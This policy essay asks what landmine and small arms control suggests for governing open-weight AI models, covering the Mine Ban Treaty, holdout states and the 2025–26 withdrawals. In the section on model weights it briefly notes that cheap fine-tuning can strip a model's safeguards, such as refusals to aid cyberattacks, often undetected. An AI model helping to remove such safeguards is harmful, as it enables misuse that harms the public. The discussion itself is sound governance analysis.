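# Lessons from landmine and small arms control for governing open AI models

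## Cheap weapons, open model weights and the states that stay outside the rules

Anti-personnel mines and small arms are among the cheapest and most widespread weapons in the world, used by armies, guerrillas, militias and gangs. Since the 1990s governments and campaigners have negotiated international rules on both, often over the objections of the largest military powers or without their participation. The results of those rules are relevant to a newer problem. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish their models as files that anyone can download, copy and alter, and that no government can recall.

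### The weapons and why they spread

An anti-personnel mine explodes from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' yearly survey, *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), also counts home-made devices that the victim sets off. Most anti-personnel mines are small, roughly 7 to 16 centimetres across, and the simplest cost a few dollars. Soldiers lay them to slow attackers, steer them towards places the defenders are ready to fire on, or stop them removing nearby anti-tank mines. Once laid, a mine needs nobody to operate it. Anyone who comes by can set it off, even decades after the army that laid it has left.

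Anti-personnel mines are also fairly easy to make. More than 50 states have produced them. In 2025 the Campaign still listed 12 as producers, though only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing them; the other eight had not promised to stop for good. Armed groups in Colombia, Myanmar, Yemen and elsewhere have built improvised mines without arms factories. Improvised mines caused 2,077 recorded casualties in 2024, more than any other type. Volunteers in Ukraine have appealed on social media for parts to make 10,000 mines with 3D printers. Nobody has a firm world total of mines, but states still hold millions in their stockpiles, according to a UN Human Rights report that YubaNet (2026) summarised. Mines contaminated at least 58 states and territories in 2025.

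Small arms and light weapons are weapons that one person or a small crew can carry and use, from pistols to portable missiles. According to The Trace, an American newsroom that covers gun violence, guns are hard to track because they are small, cheap, made by many manufacturers and comparatively lightly regulated. The Small Arms Survey, a research project at Geneva's Graduate Institute, published the standard count in its release *More than one billion firearms in the world*, which covers firearms but not portable missiles. The Survey estimated that, as of 2017, civilians held 857 million firearms (85 per cent of the total), armed forces 133 million and law enforcement agencies 23 million. Americans alone owned 393 million, about 121 for every 100 residents.

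That total is less certain than it looks, because only 28 countries had released information on their military stocks and the Survey had to estimate the rest. It is also getting old, and the Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* page still gives the 2017 number. Where the state has little control, counting is close to guesswork. *Monitoring Civilian Firearms in Borderlands* (Carlson and Wairagu, 2026) describes a county in northern Kenya where officials estimate the number of guns by applying a fixed 10 per cent ratio to the household census. The estimate therefore changes only when a new census appears. It also places most of the guns in the crowded towns, although demand is probably highest on the grazing routes and along the border.

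The upward trend in small arms is clearer than the total number. The estimated number of guns held by civilians rose from 650 million in 2006 to 857 million in 2017, although some countries' figures changed for reasons other than new guns. The Small Arms Survey's *Global update* shows reported exports of small arms rising from $5 billion in 2019 to $9.2 billion in 2024, far faster than inflation.

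Who holds the guns matters to anyone writing a rule. The Small Arms Survey (2007) judged state arsenals much easier to address through policy than private holdings because armies and some police forces keep inventories. But state arsenals contain fewer guns than private holdings. Non-state armed groups, meaning organised armed forces that are not under a government's authority, hold fewer still. The Small Arms Survey's *Estimating Civilian Owned Firearms* (2011) put their holdings at 1.1 to 1.8 million firearms, under 0.3 per cent of the civilian total at the time. Because a group can do a great deal of harm with a small share of the world's guns, a rule that secures most of them may still miss the ones that matter most.

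### Model weights, and why nobody can recall them

The core of an AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the training data. The finished weights can be stored in a file. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute (processing hardware and the time to use it), but running the finished model takes much less.

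With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers use the model through a service. The developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, fix a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the more familiar term "open source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests.

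Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behaviour of an existing model. It costs little compared with the original training, and people mostly use it to fit a general model to a particular job. It can also remove safeguards, such as a model's trained refusal to help with a cyberattack. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by accident, and they note that standard evaluations often fail to detect the damage.

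A developer cannot recall published model weights because each download is a complete working copy. It runs on its owner's computer without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot correct or disable it, and the owner can pass on perfect copies. Deleting the original or issuing a safer version does not affect earlier copies. Licence terms help only a little. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest.

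### Treaties, political commitments and norms

States that do share an interest can express it in more than one form. A treaty is law only for the states that join it. A politically binding instrument, such as the UN's 2001 programme on small arms, is a commitment that governments have agreed to but that nobody can enforce as treaty law. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct. It may grow out of a treaty or come before one, and it can affect actors who are not legally bound, such as a government that never signed or a rebel commander who cannot sign.

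*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds two more forms: customary international law, which arises from what states do over time, and tacit agreements that the parties never spell out. CNAS argues that in the heat of war, armies hold back because they fear the enemy will reply in kind, and that foreign disapproval does not stop them. If that is right, a norm against mines should be weakest when an army most wants to lay them.

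Many international meetings work by consensus, adopting a text only if no participating state objects, so one government can block what all the others want. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and on technology with both civilian and military uses, decides in this way. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) records the accusation that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to the group's control lists. Often the prospect of an objection is enough to make drafters weaken a text in advance. The merit of consensus is that any text adopted has the assent of every participating state. Governments that want more must either settle for weaker wording, as the states behind the UN small arms programme did, or leave and negotiate among the willing, as supporters of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty did.

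### Four questions for every case

The cases differ a good deal, so it helps to ask the same questions of each. One is at what stage of a weapon's life the rule acts, since a rule can work well at one stage and have no effect at the next. CNAS sorts arms control agreements by stage: some block access to the underlying technology, some prohibit development, production or stockpiling, some cap quantities, and some restrict only use in war. Small arms rules add measures for the years between production and use. Marking puts an identifying sign, usually a serial number, on each gun. Tracing uses records to follow the gun from its origin to the point where it left lawful hands. Stockpile management means counting, guarding, storing and disposing of weapons that are not in use, in large part to prevent diversion, the passage of a weapon from a lawful holder or route to an unauthorised one.

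A holdout state is one that remains outside an agreement or rejects its central obligations. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom CNAS quotes, argues that it is hard to call a ban successful if the vast majority of states ratify it but the states that produce or use the weapon do not. The Mine Ban Treaty is open to this criticism because China, India, Russia and the United States remained outside it in late 2026, when it had 162 members. Its defenders can reply that membership is the wrong measure of success if holdouts change their conduct anyway.

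Whether they did is an empirical question that needs separate answers for members, holdouts and armed groups, because a world total can hide opposite trends. Members may destroy their stocks while a holdout builds new ones and a militia starts making its own.

Showing that the rule caused the change is harder than any of these. Mine-laying is an example. In the first Landmine Monitor report, Human Rights Watch cites a 1993 estimate by US government experts that combatants had laid more than 65 million anti-personnel mines in the previous fifteen years, an average of over four million a year. For the mid-1990s, it cites a United Nations and US government estimate of some 2.5 million a year. Both figures are rough and they may not be comparable. At face value, they amount to a fall of around 40 per cent before the treaty had opened for signature. The campaign for a ban began in 1992, so early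 pressure may have had some effect, but fewer or smaller wars would produce the same fall without any rule.

Casualty counts can mislead in the other direction. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, had the most victims. In Syria, the figure rose by more than half, to 1,602, largely because civilians returned to land that combatants had mined before the Assad government fell. This rise is not evidence that anyone laid more mines that year. A state at war that had mines in stock and did not use them would be better evidence that a rule works. A holdout's stated reasons for changing course are also some evidence, although governments like to say they acted on principle when they would have done the same thing anyway.

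### Why not compare AI with nuclear weapons?

Wasil and colleagues look to nuclear agreements, among others, for lessons about AI. The nuclear agreements depend on things that inspectors can visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that states are not secretly building nuclear facilities. Under START I, a treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, inspectors monitored certain sites around the clock and examined every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. That method works because missiles are big, but a file of model weights fits on a portable drive and can be sent over the internet.

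The number of states that must agree also matters. Only a few states can obtain nuclear weapons, so only a few have to agree to control them, while CNAS expects control of a widely held weapon to last only if many more states agree. Mines, guns and downloaded models are all widely held. Some of the people who have them are beyond the reach of diplomatic negotiations, and any rule has to work without an inspector at every site.

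Copying a model resembles the spread of guns more closely than training one resembles their manufacture. Few developers can afford the compute needed to train a leading model. Training is therefore more like the nuclear case, with a small number of large sites and a possible chokepoint, meaning a stage that most users must pass through and where a rule can apply. A model begins to spread the way guns do only after its developer publishes the weights.

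Even there, the comparison with weapons is doubtful, because model weights are information and can be copied almost for free. Someone has to make each rifle, and destroying one reduces the supply, whereas deleting one copy of a model's weights leaves the others intact. Most uses of these models are also lawful. Hugging Face, the main public library of such files, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and researchers and small firms rely on models they could never afford to train. CNAS distinguishes AI from landmines and missiles because it is a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses. It concludes that a ban on all military AI is probably out of reach, but that limits on particular uses may be possible. Guns are a closer comparison in this respect. Civilians own hundreds of millions of them, many lawfully, and the international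 rules on small arms have targeted illicit trade and leakage without restricting ownership itself.

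## The 1997 landmine ban and the states that never joined

### A treaty that did not need everyone

International law already covered mines when the campaign for a ban began. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which governments agreed at the UN in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. One of its protocols deals with mines, but it left anti-personnel mines legal. When governments met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen the protocol, they needed consensus, and the states that used mines most would accept only modest limits, according to *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a history of the ban by the newsletter Global Rift.

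Governments adopted the amended protocol on 3 May 1996. The protocol requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves and to have a backup feature that makes them inert if self-destruction fails. Common detection equipment must be able to find them. Armies must also record their minefields, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and deal with the mines once the fighting ends. They may still lay long-lived mines by hand if they fence and watch the area. The United States, Russia, China and India all later accepted the amended protocol, and it remains the main mine treaty that binds them.

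Six aid, medical and human rights organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. They included Handicap International, which fitted artificial limbs, and the Mines Advisory Group, which cleared minefields. The Campaign says its founders had seen mines injure people and hold back development wherever they worked, and had concluded that only a complete ban would solve the problem. Their staff had evidence of harm that defence ministries did not collect, such as amputations among farmers and children years after a war. Survivors also campaigned for the ban. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, campaigned abroad and accepted the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize on the Campaign's behalf.

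Global estimates of the number of mines were weaker than the evidence from clinics and villages. The Nobel committee wrote that there were probably more than 100 million mines in the ground, but no survey supported that figure. In 1998 the US State Department put the total at 60 to 70 million. The uncertainty did the campaign little harm, perhaps because a weapon that maims a child ten years after a ceasefire is hard to defend however many are in the ground.

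In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference in Ottawa for 50 states and 24 observers. At its close he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a treaty, although they had not yet agreed on a text. This moved the question out of the forum where any state could block it. Canada's Library of Parliament, which Global Rift cites, describes this as a deliberate decision to bypass the UN's consensus bodies and work with campaign groups and a coalition of like-minded small and middle powers.

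Austria supplied a draft treaty, which governments worked on at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels in the first half of 1997 before negotiating the final text in Oslo that September. Only states that had endorsed the aim of a total ban took part in full, while others could observe, and the rules allowed a two-thirds majority to settle disputes. The United States joined the talks late and asked for exceptions for the Korean Peninsula and for anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines, as well as a delay and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other governments refused, which left the world's strongest military power outside the treaty. If they had granted an exception for Korea, other states with dangerous borders could have asked for the same.

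On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. After 40 of them had ratified it, the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

### What members promised

The treaty forbids its members to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", in war or in peace. They also may not develop, make, buy, store or transfer these mines, or help anyone else do so. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear the land. The treaty allows no reservations, so a government cannot join and exempt one border. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by how it goes off, so it does not cover mines designed to be set off by vehicles or devices that a soldier watches and fires by remote control.

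Each member must report to the UN within 180 days of joining and then every year by 30 April. The report lists the types and numbers of mines in stock, the location of mined areas, progress in destroying and clearing mines, and any mines kept for training. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), 62 members kept mines for training, and Bangladesh and Finland each held more than 12,000.

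No standing inspectorate checks these reports, though members can ask one another for clarification and vote to send a fact-finding mission. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines filled part of the gap in June 1998 by creating Landmine Monitor, a network of researchers whose yearly survey covers both members and non-members. The Campaign says this is not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime. The researchers work from public information. Non-members do not have to report under the treaty, so the evidence on them can be tender notices, photographs of markings on captured mines, or replies to letters. South Korea's defence ministry used to answer a yearly question about production from the researchers' partners, but it did not answer in 2025. Information about non-members is therefore less certain than information about members.

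### How a rule might reach states that reject it

Three works of political science explain how a ban could affect governments that never accepted it. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Richard Price studied the campaign as it happened. Campaigners publicised the injuries and built networks inside many governments. They also linked mines to things states already condemned, such as chemical weapons and attacks on civilians. Price calls this grafting, and it let campaigners use an existing stigma instead of creating a new one.

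Price also argues that the campaign reversed the burden of proof. Armies had long treated mines as ordinary equipment, and critics had to show that mines did more harm than good. By the mid-1990s, defence ministries had to show that they could not do without them. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, weakened their case. It reviewed 26 conflicts and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. Governments that said they needed mines only until they found an alternative had already accepted that mines had to be justified.

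*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how norms spread among states. In their account, committed advocates first persuade a few governments. Once roughly a third of states have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and others join quickly, often because they care about their reputation or their standing among similar states. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a norm cascade. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Finnemore and Sikkink counted about 60 governments in favour of a landmine ban by May 1997, close to a third of all states, and twice as many signed in December. They added that some states matter more than others because the norm fails in substance without their support. Britain and France, both producers of mines, began supporting the ban in mid-1997. Finnemore and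 Sikkink thought enough such states had joined for the norm to take hold without the United States.

The cascade model fits the signing well, but Finnemore and Sikkink wrote within a year of the signing and used it as an illustration, so it is hardly an independent test. The model fits later years less well. By 2024 the treaty had 164 members, and none had joined since 2017, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024). About thirty states remained outside, including most of those with the largest armies. Five European members have since left, which one would not expect if people took the norm for granted.

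Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) examines how the mine ban affects states outside it. He compares the ban with the International Criminal Court, which smaller states also created over the objections of larger ones. He argues that a treaty with many members changes the social setting for all states, including those it does not bind. States outside the treaty have to explain themselves to governments that have given up the weapon, and they often do so in the treaty's own terms. Bower finds that several holdouts moved part of the way towards the rule without accepting it as law.

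These accounts can be tested against the record. If they are right, holdouts should defend mines in humanitarian language, use them less than before, and deny or excuse any use. If the norm really influences these states, some of this behavior should continue even in a war where mines would be useful.

### The United States: many policies, one practice

The United States began restricting anti-personnel mines before the treaty. Congress imposed a moratorium on exporting them in 1992, and in 1994 President Clinton called at the UN for their eventual elimination. After refusing to sign in 1997, his administration said it would join by 2006 if it could find suitable alternatives. President Bush dropped that aim in 2004, but promised that after 2010 the country would stop using "persistent" mines, which stay dangerous indefinitely. *Déjà Vu*, from West Point's law centre, the Lieber Institute,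 observes that every administration since Clinton's has changed course.

The Obama administration moved closest to the treaty. In June 2014, Just Security reported, it banned the production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines and said it was seeking solutions that would "ultimately" let the United States join. In September, according to *Hagel Supports Changes to U.S. Policy on Landmines* (2014), the Pentagon added that it would not use the mines outside the Korean Peninsula or help anyone outside the peninsula do what the treaty forbids. The United States has long argued that mines help protect South Korea from a North Korean invasion.

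In January 2020 the first Trump administration reversed the Obama administration's limits on antipersonnel mines, which the White House said could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage", according to Good Morning America. Commanders could now use non-persistent mines, which destroy or disable themselves, in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* notes that the responsible official gave no specific scenarios when asked what would count as exceptional. In June 2022 the Biden administration restored the Obama-era policy, which *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy* (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022) described as a return to barring use everywhere except Korea.

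Biden's policy also forbade most exports. It lasted until November 2024, when the administration agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that the administration agreed to a second batch twelve days later. According to Landmine Monitor, the two transfers seemed to reverse the 1992 moratorium. Ukraine had promised as a member of the treaty never to acquire such mines, so the delivery also put Ukraine in breach of the treaty.

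Trump rescinded Biden's policy, and in a memorandum of 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of what the administration now calls the Department of War (2025), issued an interim one without geographic limits. Hegseth described mines as a force multiplier that helps outnumbered troops channel and delay an enemy. Regional commanders can authorise the use of mines themselves and notify him afterwards. He also limited the destruction of existing stocks to mines that are unsafe or do not work, whereas the 2020 policy had continued the disposal of persistent mines in inactive stockpiles.

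Hegseth ordered officials to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, by early March 2026, and kept the interim policy in force until he signed a new one. A 2026 summary by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, still gave the December memorandum as the current position and stated that the United States had no ban on using the mines. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Carson, 2026), proposed in the House of Representatives that June, sought to cut off landmine funding for the 2027 fiscal year, but even it exempted stocks needed to defend South Korea or support Ukraine.

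American practice has varied much less than American policy. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States, which never joined the treaty, has produced no new anti-personnel mines, has used them once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and has transferred them only to Ukraine. This restraint continued under presidents who praised the treaty and presidents who rejected it, so it cannot have depended much on the wording of each policy. Either a lasting stigma or a lack of need would explain it, since American forces after 1997 have mostly fought on the offensive, with control of the air, against enemies who could not overrun them.

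The Hegseth memorandum is better evidence for Price's argument, because Hegseth wanted to lift restrictions and still kept several. American forces may not use persistent mines anywhere. Every mine they activate must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that disables it, even where the amended protocol would allow a longer-lived mine. Hegseth presented these rules as more protective of civilians than the law requires. He may also have had practical reasons, since old mines can block the advance of the army that laid them. But he defended the weapon by saying it would do little harm to civilians, which is the kind of justification the campaign set out to demand.

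### Russia, Myanmar, India and China

Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since it invaded in February 2022, and Ukraine's foreign ministry dates their use as a method of war to 2014. Markings show that some of the mines were made as recently as 2021. One of these is the POM-3, which is delivered by rocket and detonates when its sensor detects footsteps. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, its designers said in 2015 that it could tell combatants from civilians by comparing a footfall with known patterns. The claim is hard to believe, since a farmer in boots walks much like a soldier in boots. The designers evidently thought a new mine needed a humanitarian selling point, but this had no visible effect on how the army used it. In 2023 Russia became the first state to vote against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution in support of the treaty.

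The evidence from Myanmar supports the theory even less. Government forces there have increased their use of mines in the past two years. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants rose from 545 in 2022 to 1,003 in 2023 and 2,029 in 2024, according to BNI's *Myanmar records world's highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. Almost two thirds of the country's townships now have some contamination, according to one of the survey's authors, quoted in an Associated Press story republished by ABC News. The military government had already lost most of its foreign standing through the 2021 coup, so disapproval from treaty members could do it little further harm.

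India and China are harder to judge. India mined long stretches of its border with Pakistan during the military standoff of 2001 and 2002. In 2020 it announced plans to make more anti-personnel mines at home and stop importing them, and at the end of 2021 its army reportedly received the first of 700,000 mines of a new type. But the Campaign's researchers found no recent use by Indian government forces, and there was no sign of further production in tender notices from late 2024 and early 2025. China remains on the list of producers mainly because it has never promised to stop, and researchers have not found it making or laying mines. It has fought no major war since the treaty, so it has given up very little by holding back.

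Of the 31 states outside the treaty in late 2025, the researchers named four whose forces had used anti-personnel mines since mid-2024: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. The last two reportedly laid them along their borders. The other 27 had no recorded use in that period, but this is limited evidence of restraint because many of them may have had no occasion to lay mines.

### Fewer producers, almost no open trade

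Production is better evidence than use, because a state can make mines in peacetime. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts more than 50 states that have made anti-personnel mines, of which about 40 have stopped. Most of these are members of the treaty, but Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped while outside it. A government may stop because it already has enough mines, but that would explain a pause and not a public decision to give up production.

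The list partly measures declared intentions. The Campaign removed the United States in 2014, restored it in 2020 and removed it again in 2022 after changes in US policy, although no American factory made a mine in those years. The 2025 edition went to press before Hegseth again allowed the production of self-destructing mines. South Korea is listed as an active producer or developer, but its last known production was a batch of 4,000 in 2011. It is now developing an artillery-fired mine, with mass production planned for 2030 or 2031. A count of states also does not measure volume. Finland stopped making mines decades ago and has since left the treaty. It now plans to buy one million from domestic manufacturers for €100 million, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). That order is larger than India's reported 700,000.

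Open trade in landmines has nearly disappeared. For 2024 and 2025, the researchers listed only the two American transfers to Ukraine and an Iranian advertisement offering mines for export, though they would have missed any secret deals. The decline is notable because states outside the treaty can sell mines without breaking any treaty they have joined, and the American moratorium is only national law. But with more than 160 states in the treaty, most potential customers cannot legally buy mines. This may be the most direct way the ban has constrained states outside it, and it does not depend on sellers feeling any stigma.

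### What the casualty figures measure

Landmine Monitor has counted casualties since 1999. Its totals cover people killed or injured by any kind of mine or by other explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells. The figures below are for selected years, as the Monitor first published them, with those for the earlier years rounded. It later revised some of them upwards.

| Year | People recorded killed or injured |
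|---|---|
| 1999 | about 9,000 |
| 2013 | about 3,300 |
| 2016 | about 8,600 |
| 2020 | about 7,100 |
| 2022 | about 4,700 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

The fall in recorded casualties up to 2013 is probably real, and may be larger than it looks, because researchers were getting better at finding cases during that time. After that, the total rose and fell with particular wars, including those in Syria, Yemen, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Between 2022 and 2024, recorded casualties rose by nearly 1,600 worldwide and by almost 1,500 in Myanmar.

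The latest rise, by contrast, came mostly from Syria, where civilians have been returning. Syria accounts for about 590 of the 650 additional casualties in 2025 compared with 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) states that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the 2025 toll. New use plainly did in Myanmar and Ukraine, but Myanmar's figure fell slightly from 2024, to 1,891. Worldwide, recorded injuries rose from 4,325 to 4,930 while deaths hardly changed, from 1,945 to 1,955, judging by the 2025 figures in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian report on the new survey.

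Myanmar and Syria, both outside the treaty, account for nearly all of the net increase since 2022. That is some evidence that membership helps, but the increase could equally reflect the wars in both countries. Treaty members also made up 36 of the 52 countries and areas with recorded casualties in 2024, and many of the victims there had stepped on old mines or on devices laid by armed groups.

Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines are more relevant to the ban. They tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, the most since 2011. BNI reports that anti-personnel mines caused two thirds of Myanmar's casualties in 2024, or about 1,350. If most of those mines were factory-made, the Myanmar army's war, along with the looting and copying of its mines, could account for most of the 1,540 casualties worldwide.

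### Did the treaty change the holdouts?

Mines had little value for most states in the wars they expected to fight in 1997, which may be why governments gave them up. The Red Cross study of 1996 supports this explanation, and it fits the speed with which so many states signed. But mines have since become more valuable to some of those states. They are most useful to a defender holding a long front with too few soldiers, which describes Ukraine since 2022 and the war that states on Russia's border are planning for. Russia's army lays them in large numbers, and Hegseth's staff expect to need them. The treaty may have looked stronger than it was because it began in a quiet period.

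The decline in wars between states also helps to explain why mine use fell from 1999 to 2013. Few governments in those years faced an invasion or fought along a fixed front, so few had reason to lay large minefields. Falling use is therefore weaker evidence that the ban worked. The decline in wars explains less about production, because armies normally buy for wars that have not started, and nuclear powers have gone on buying missiles through decades of peace.

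Clearance can lower casualties even if no army changes its policy on mines. Global Rift reports that donors and affected states spent $1.07 billion on clearance and related work in 2024, and that the number of states with land contaminated by anti-personnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from MAG, the clearance charity formerly known as the Mines Advisory Group, lists at least 65 states and areas for 2025, but that figure includes suspected contamination. The treaty deserves some of the credit, because it gives members a deadline and helps them ask for money, but the United States, which never joined, has also been among the three largest donors. In addition, 80 per cent of the land that members released in 2024 was released without digging, after surveys found no evidence of mines.

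A simple statistical comparison of members with non-members would not settle how much effect the treaty has had. Governments chose whether to join, and those with the least use for mines gave up the least by joining. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties that ask for little beyond what they would have done anyway. Such a comparison could therefore overstate the treaty's effect, but it could also understate it if Price and Bower are right that the treaty restrains outsiders too. In any case, too few holdouts both fought a war and had mines to lay to give much statistical confidence.

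The United States shows how a holdout's behaviour can change with its need for mines. It kept a large stock and stayed outside the treaty. For more than thirty years it exported no anti-personnel mines, although no treaty stopped it and several presidents wanted fewer limits on mine policy. In 2024, an administration that had promised to move towards the ban sent mines to Ukraine, which was short of infantry and losing ground. The stigma, or the trouble of defending an exception, had outweighed a small military benefit but did not outweigh a large one. For Russia and Myanmar, which valued mines more and foreign approval less, the military benefit had outweighed these concerns earlier.

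## The withdrawals from the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026

No state had left the Mine Ban Treaty before 2025. Then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all NATO members with a land border with Russia, left in under eight months. Ukraine, already at war, said it would suspend the treaty until the fighting ended. The five that left had accepted the ban as law and destroyed their stocks, so their withdrawals show what members do once they expect to need mines. That is a harder test of the norm than the conduct of states that never joined.

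### The exit clause and the five departures

Article 20 of the treaty gives every member the right to leave. The government must notify the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explain its reasons in full. The exit takes effect six months later, but if the country is in an armed conflict at that point, it stays in the treaty until the conflict ends. This gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

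The dates of notice below come from Human Rights Watch (2025), and each exit followed six months later.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

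All five governments cited the growing military threat from Russia, according to Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*. Ministers from the three Baltic states and Poland jointly made this case in March 2025, saying their armies needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. They promised to keep respecting humanitarian law and protecting civilians in war.

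Each country stressed different reasons for leaving. Lithuanian ministers objected to giving up a weapon that Russia was free to use. Latvian legislators, the first to vote for leaving, wanted the army to have every possible means of defence if Russia attacked. Poland wanted mines for East Shield, its fortification programme along the borders with Belarus and Russia's Kaliningrad region. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said his country faced no immediate threat but wanted more ways to prepare for a worse security situation. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, stressed solidarity within the region and said Estonia had no plans to develop, stockpile or use anti-personnel mines.

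### Why Russia's minefields mattered

In the summer of 2023, Ukraine tried to break through Russian lines in the south. Dense minefields did much to stop the attack, because Ukrainian units had to clear narrow lanes under artillery and drone fire. Global Rift quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as saying that Russia's mass use of anti-personnel mines since 2022 has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Governments along NATO's eastern border could see that mines still helped a defender, and that not using mines themselves would not protect their soldiers from Russian mines.

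The battle is weak evidence for anti-personnel mines because the minefields also contained anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows, and those stopped the vehicles. The anti-personnel mines mainly slowed the soldiers who came to clear a path. No one has measured how much this delay helped the defense, and a defender can get part of the same effect by covering an anti-tank minefield with artillery and drones.

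The harm to civilians is clearer. Human Rights Watch reported that Russian forces had modified commercial drones to scatter anti-personnel mines in and around Kherson, killing dozens of civilians and injuring hundreds. In February 2026 Ukraine's mine action authorities estimated that about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country, may contain mines or unexploded ordnance.

It is hard to say how far Russia's use of mines caused the exits, because the mines came with the invasion. A neighbour that feared invasion might have wanted every available weapon even if Russia had laid no mines. The five governments also waited more than three years after the February 2022 invasion, until the spring of 2025, when European governments had new doubts about American protection. Russia's mine use made the exits much easier to justify at home, but was probably not enough to cause them.

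### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine announced on 29 June 2025 that it would withdraw from the treaty, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025). Under the wartime rule in Article 20, a withdrawal could not have taken effect until the war was over. In July Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. UN News (2025) summarised Ukraine's position as being that a state may suspend certain obligations while it fights an international armed conflict.

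The mine ban treaty has no provision for suspension. It prohibits mines in all circumstances, and its withdrawal clause explicitly covers war. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may suspend a treaty if the text provides for it or if every other party consents, and neither condition was met. The Convention also allows suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, and the governments that wrote the mine ban plainly foresaw war.

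Self-defence gives Ukraine a better argument. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, concluded in 2011 that a state defending itself may suspend a treaty that prevents it from doing so. But the commission's commentary excludes treaties designed to apply in armed conflict, such as the mine ban. Ukraine also cannot treat Russian mine-laying as a breach that releases it from the ban, because Russia never joined.

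Russia may lay mines within the looser limits of the 1996 protocol, while Ukraine, which it invaded, cannot leave the stricter treaty until the war ends. This is harsh on Ukraine, but letting members leave during a war would be worse for the treaty, because most mines are laid in wars.

Ukraine was already in breach on another count, because it missed its June 2010 deadline to destroy its stockpile. Landmine Monitor (2025) lists it with Greece as one of two members that still had not finished. Photographs and videos on social media increasingly suggest that Ukrainian forces laid anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025, some of them apparently by drone, but the scale is unknown. Ukrainian companies and individuals also appear to be making the mines. ReliefWeb's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) reports that Mine Action Review, a research group that tracks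 clearance, judged Ukraine's use of mines and its attempted suspension to be grave breaches.

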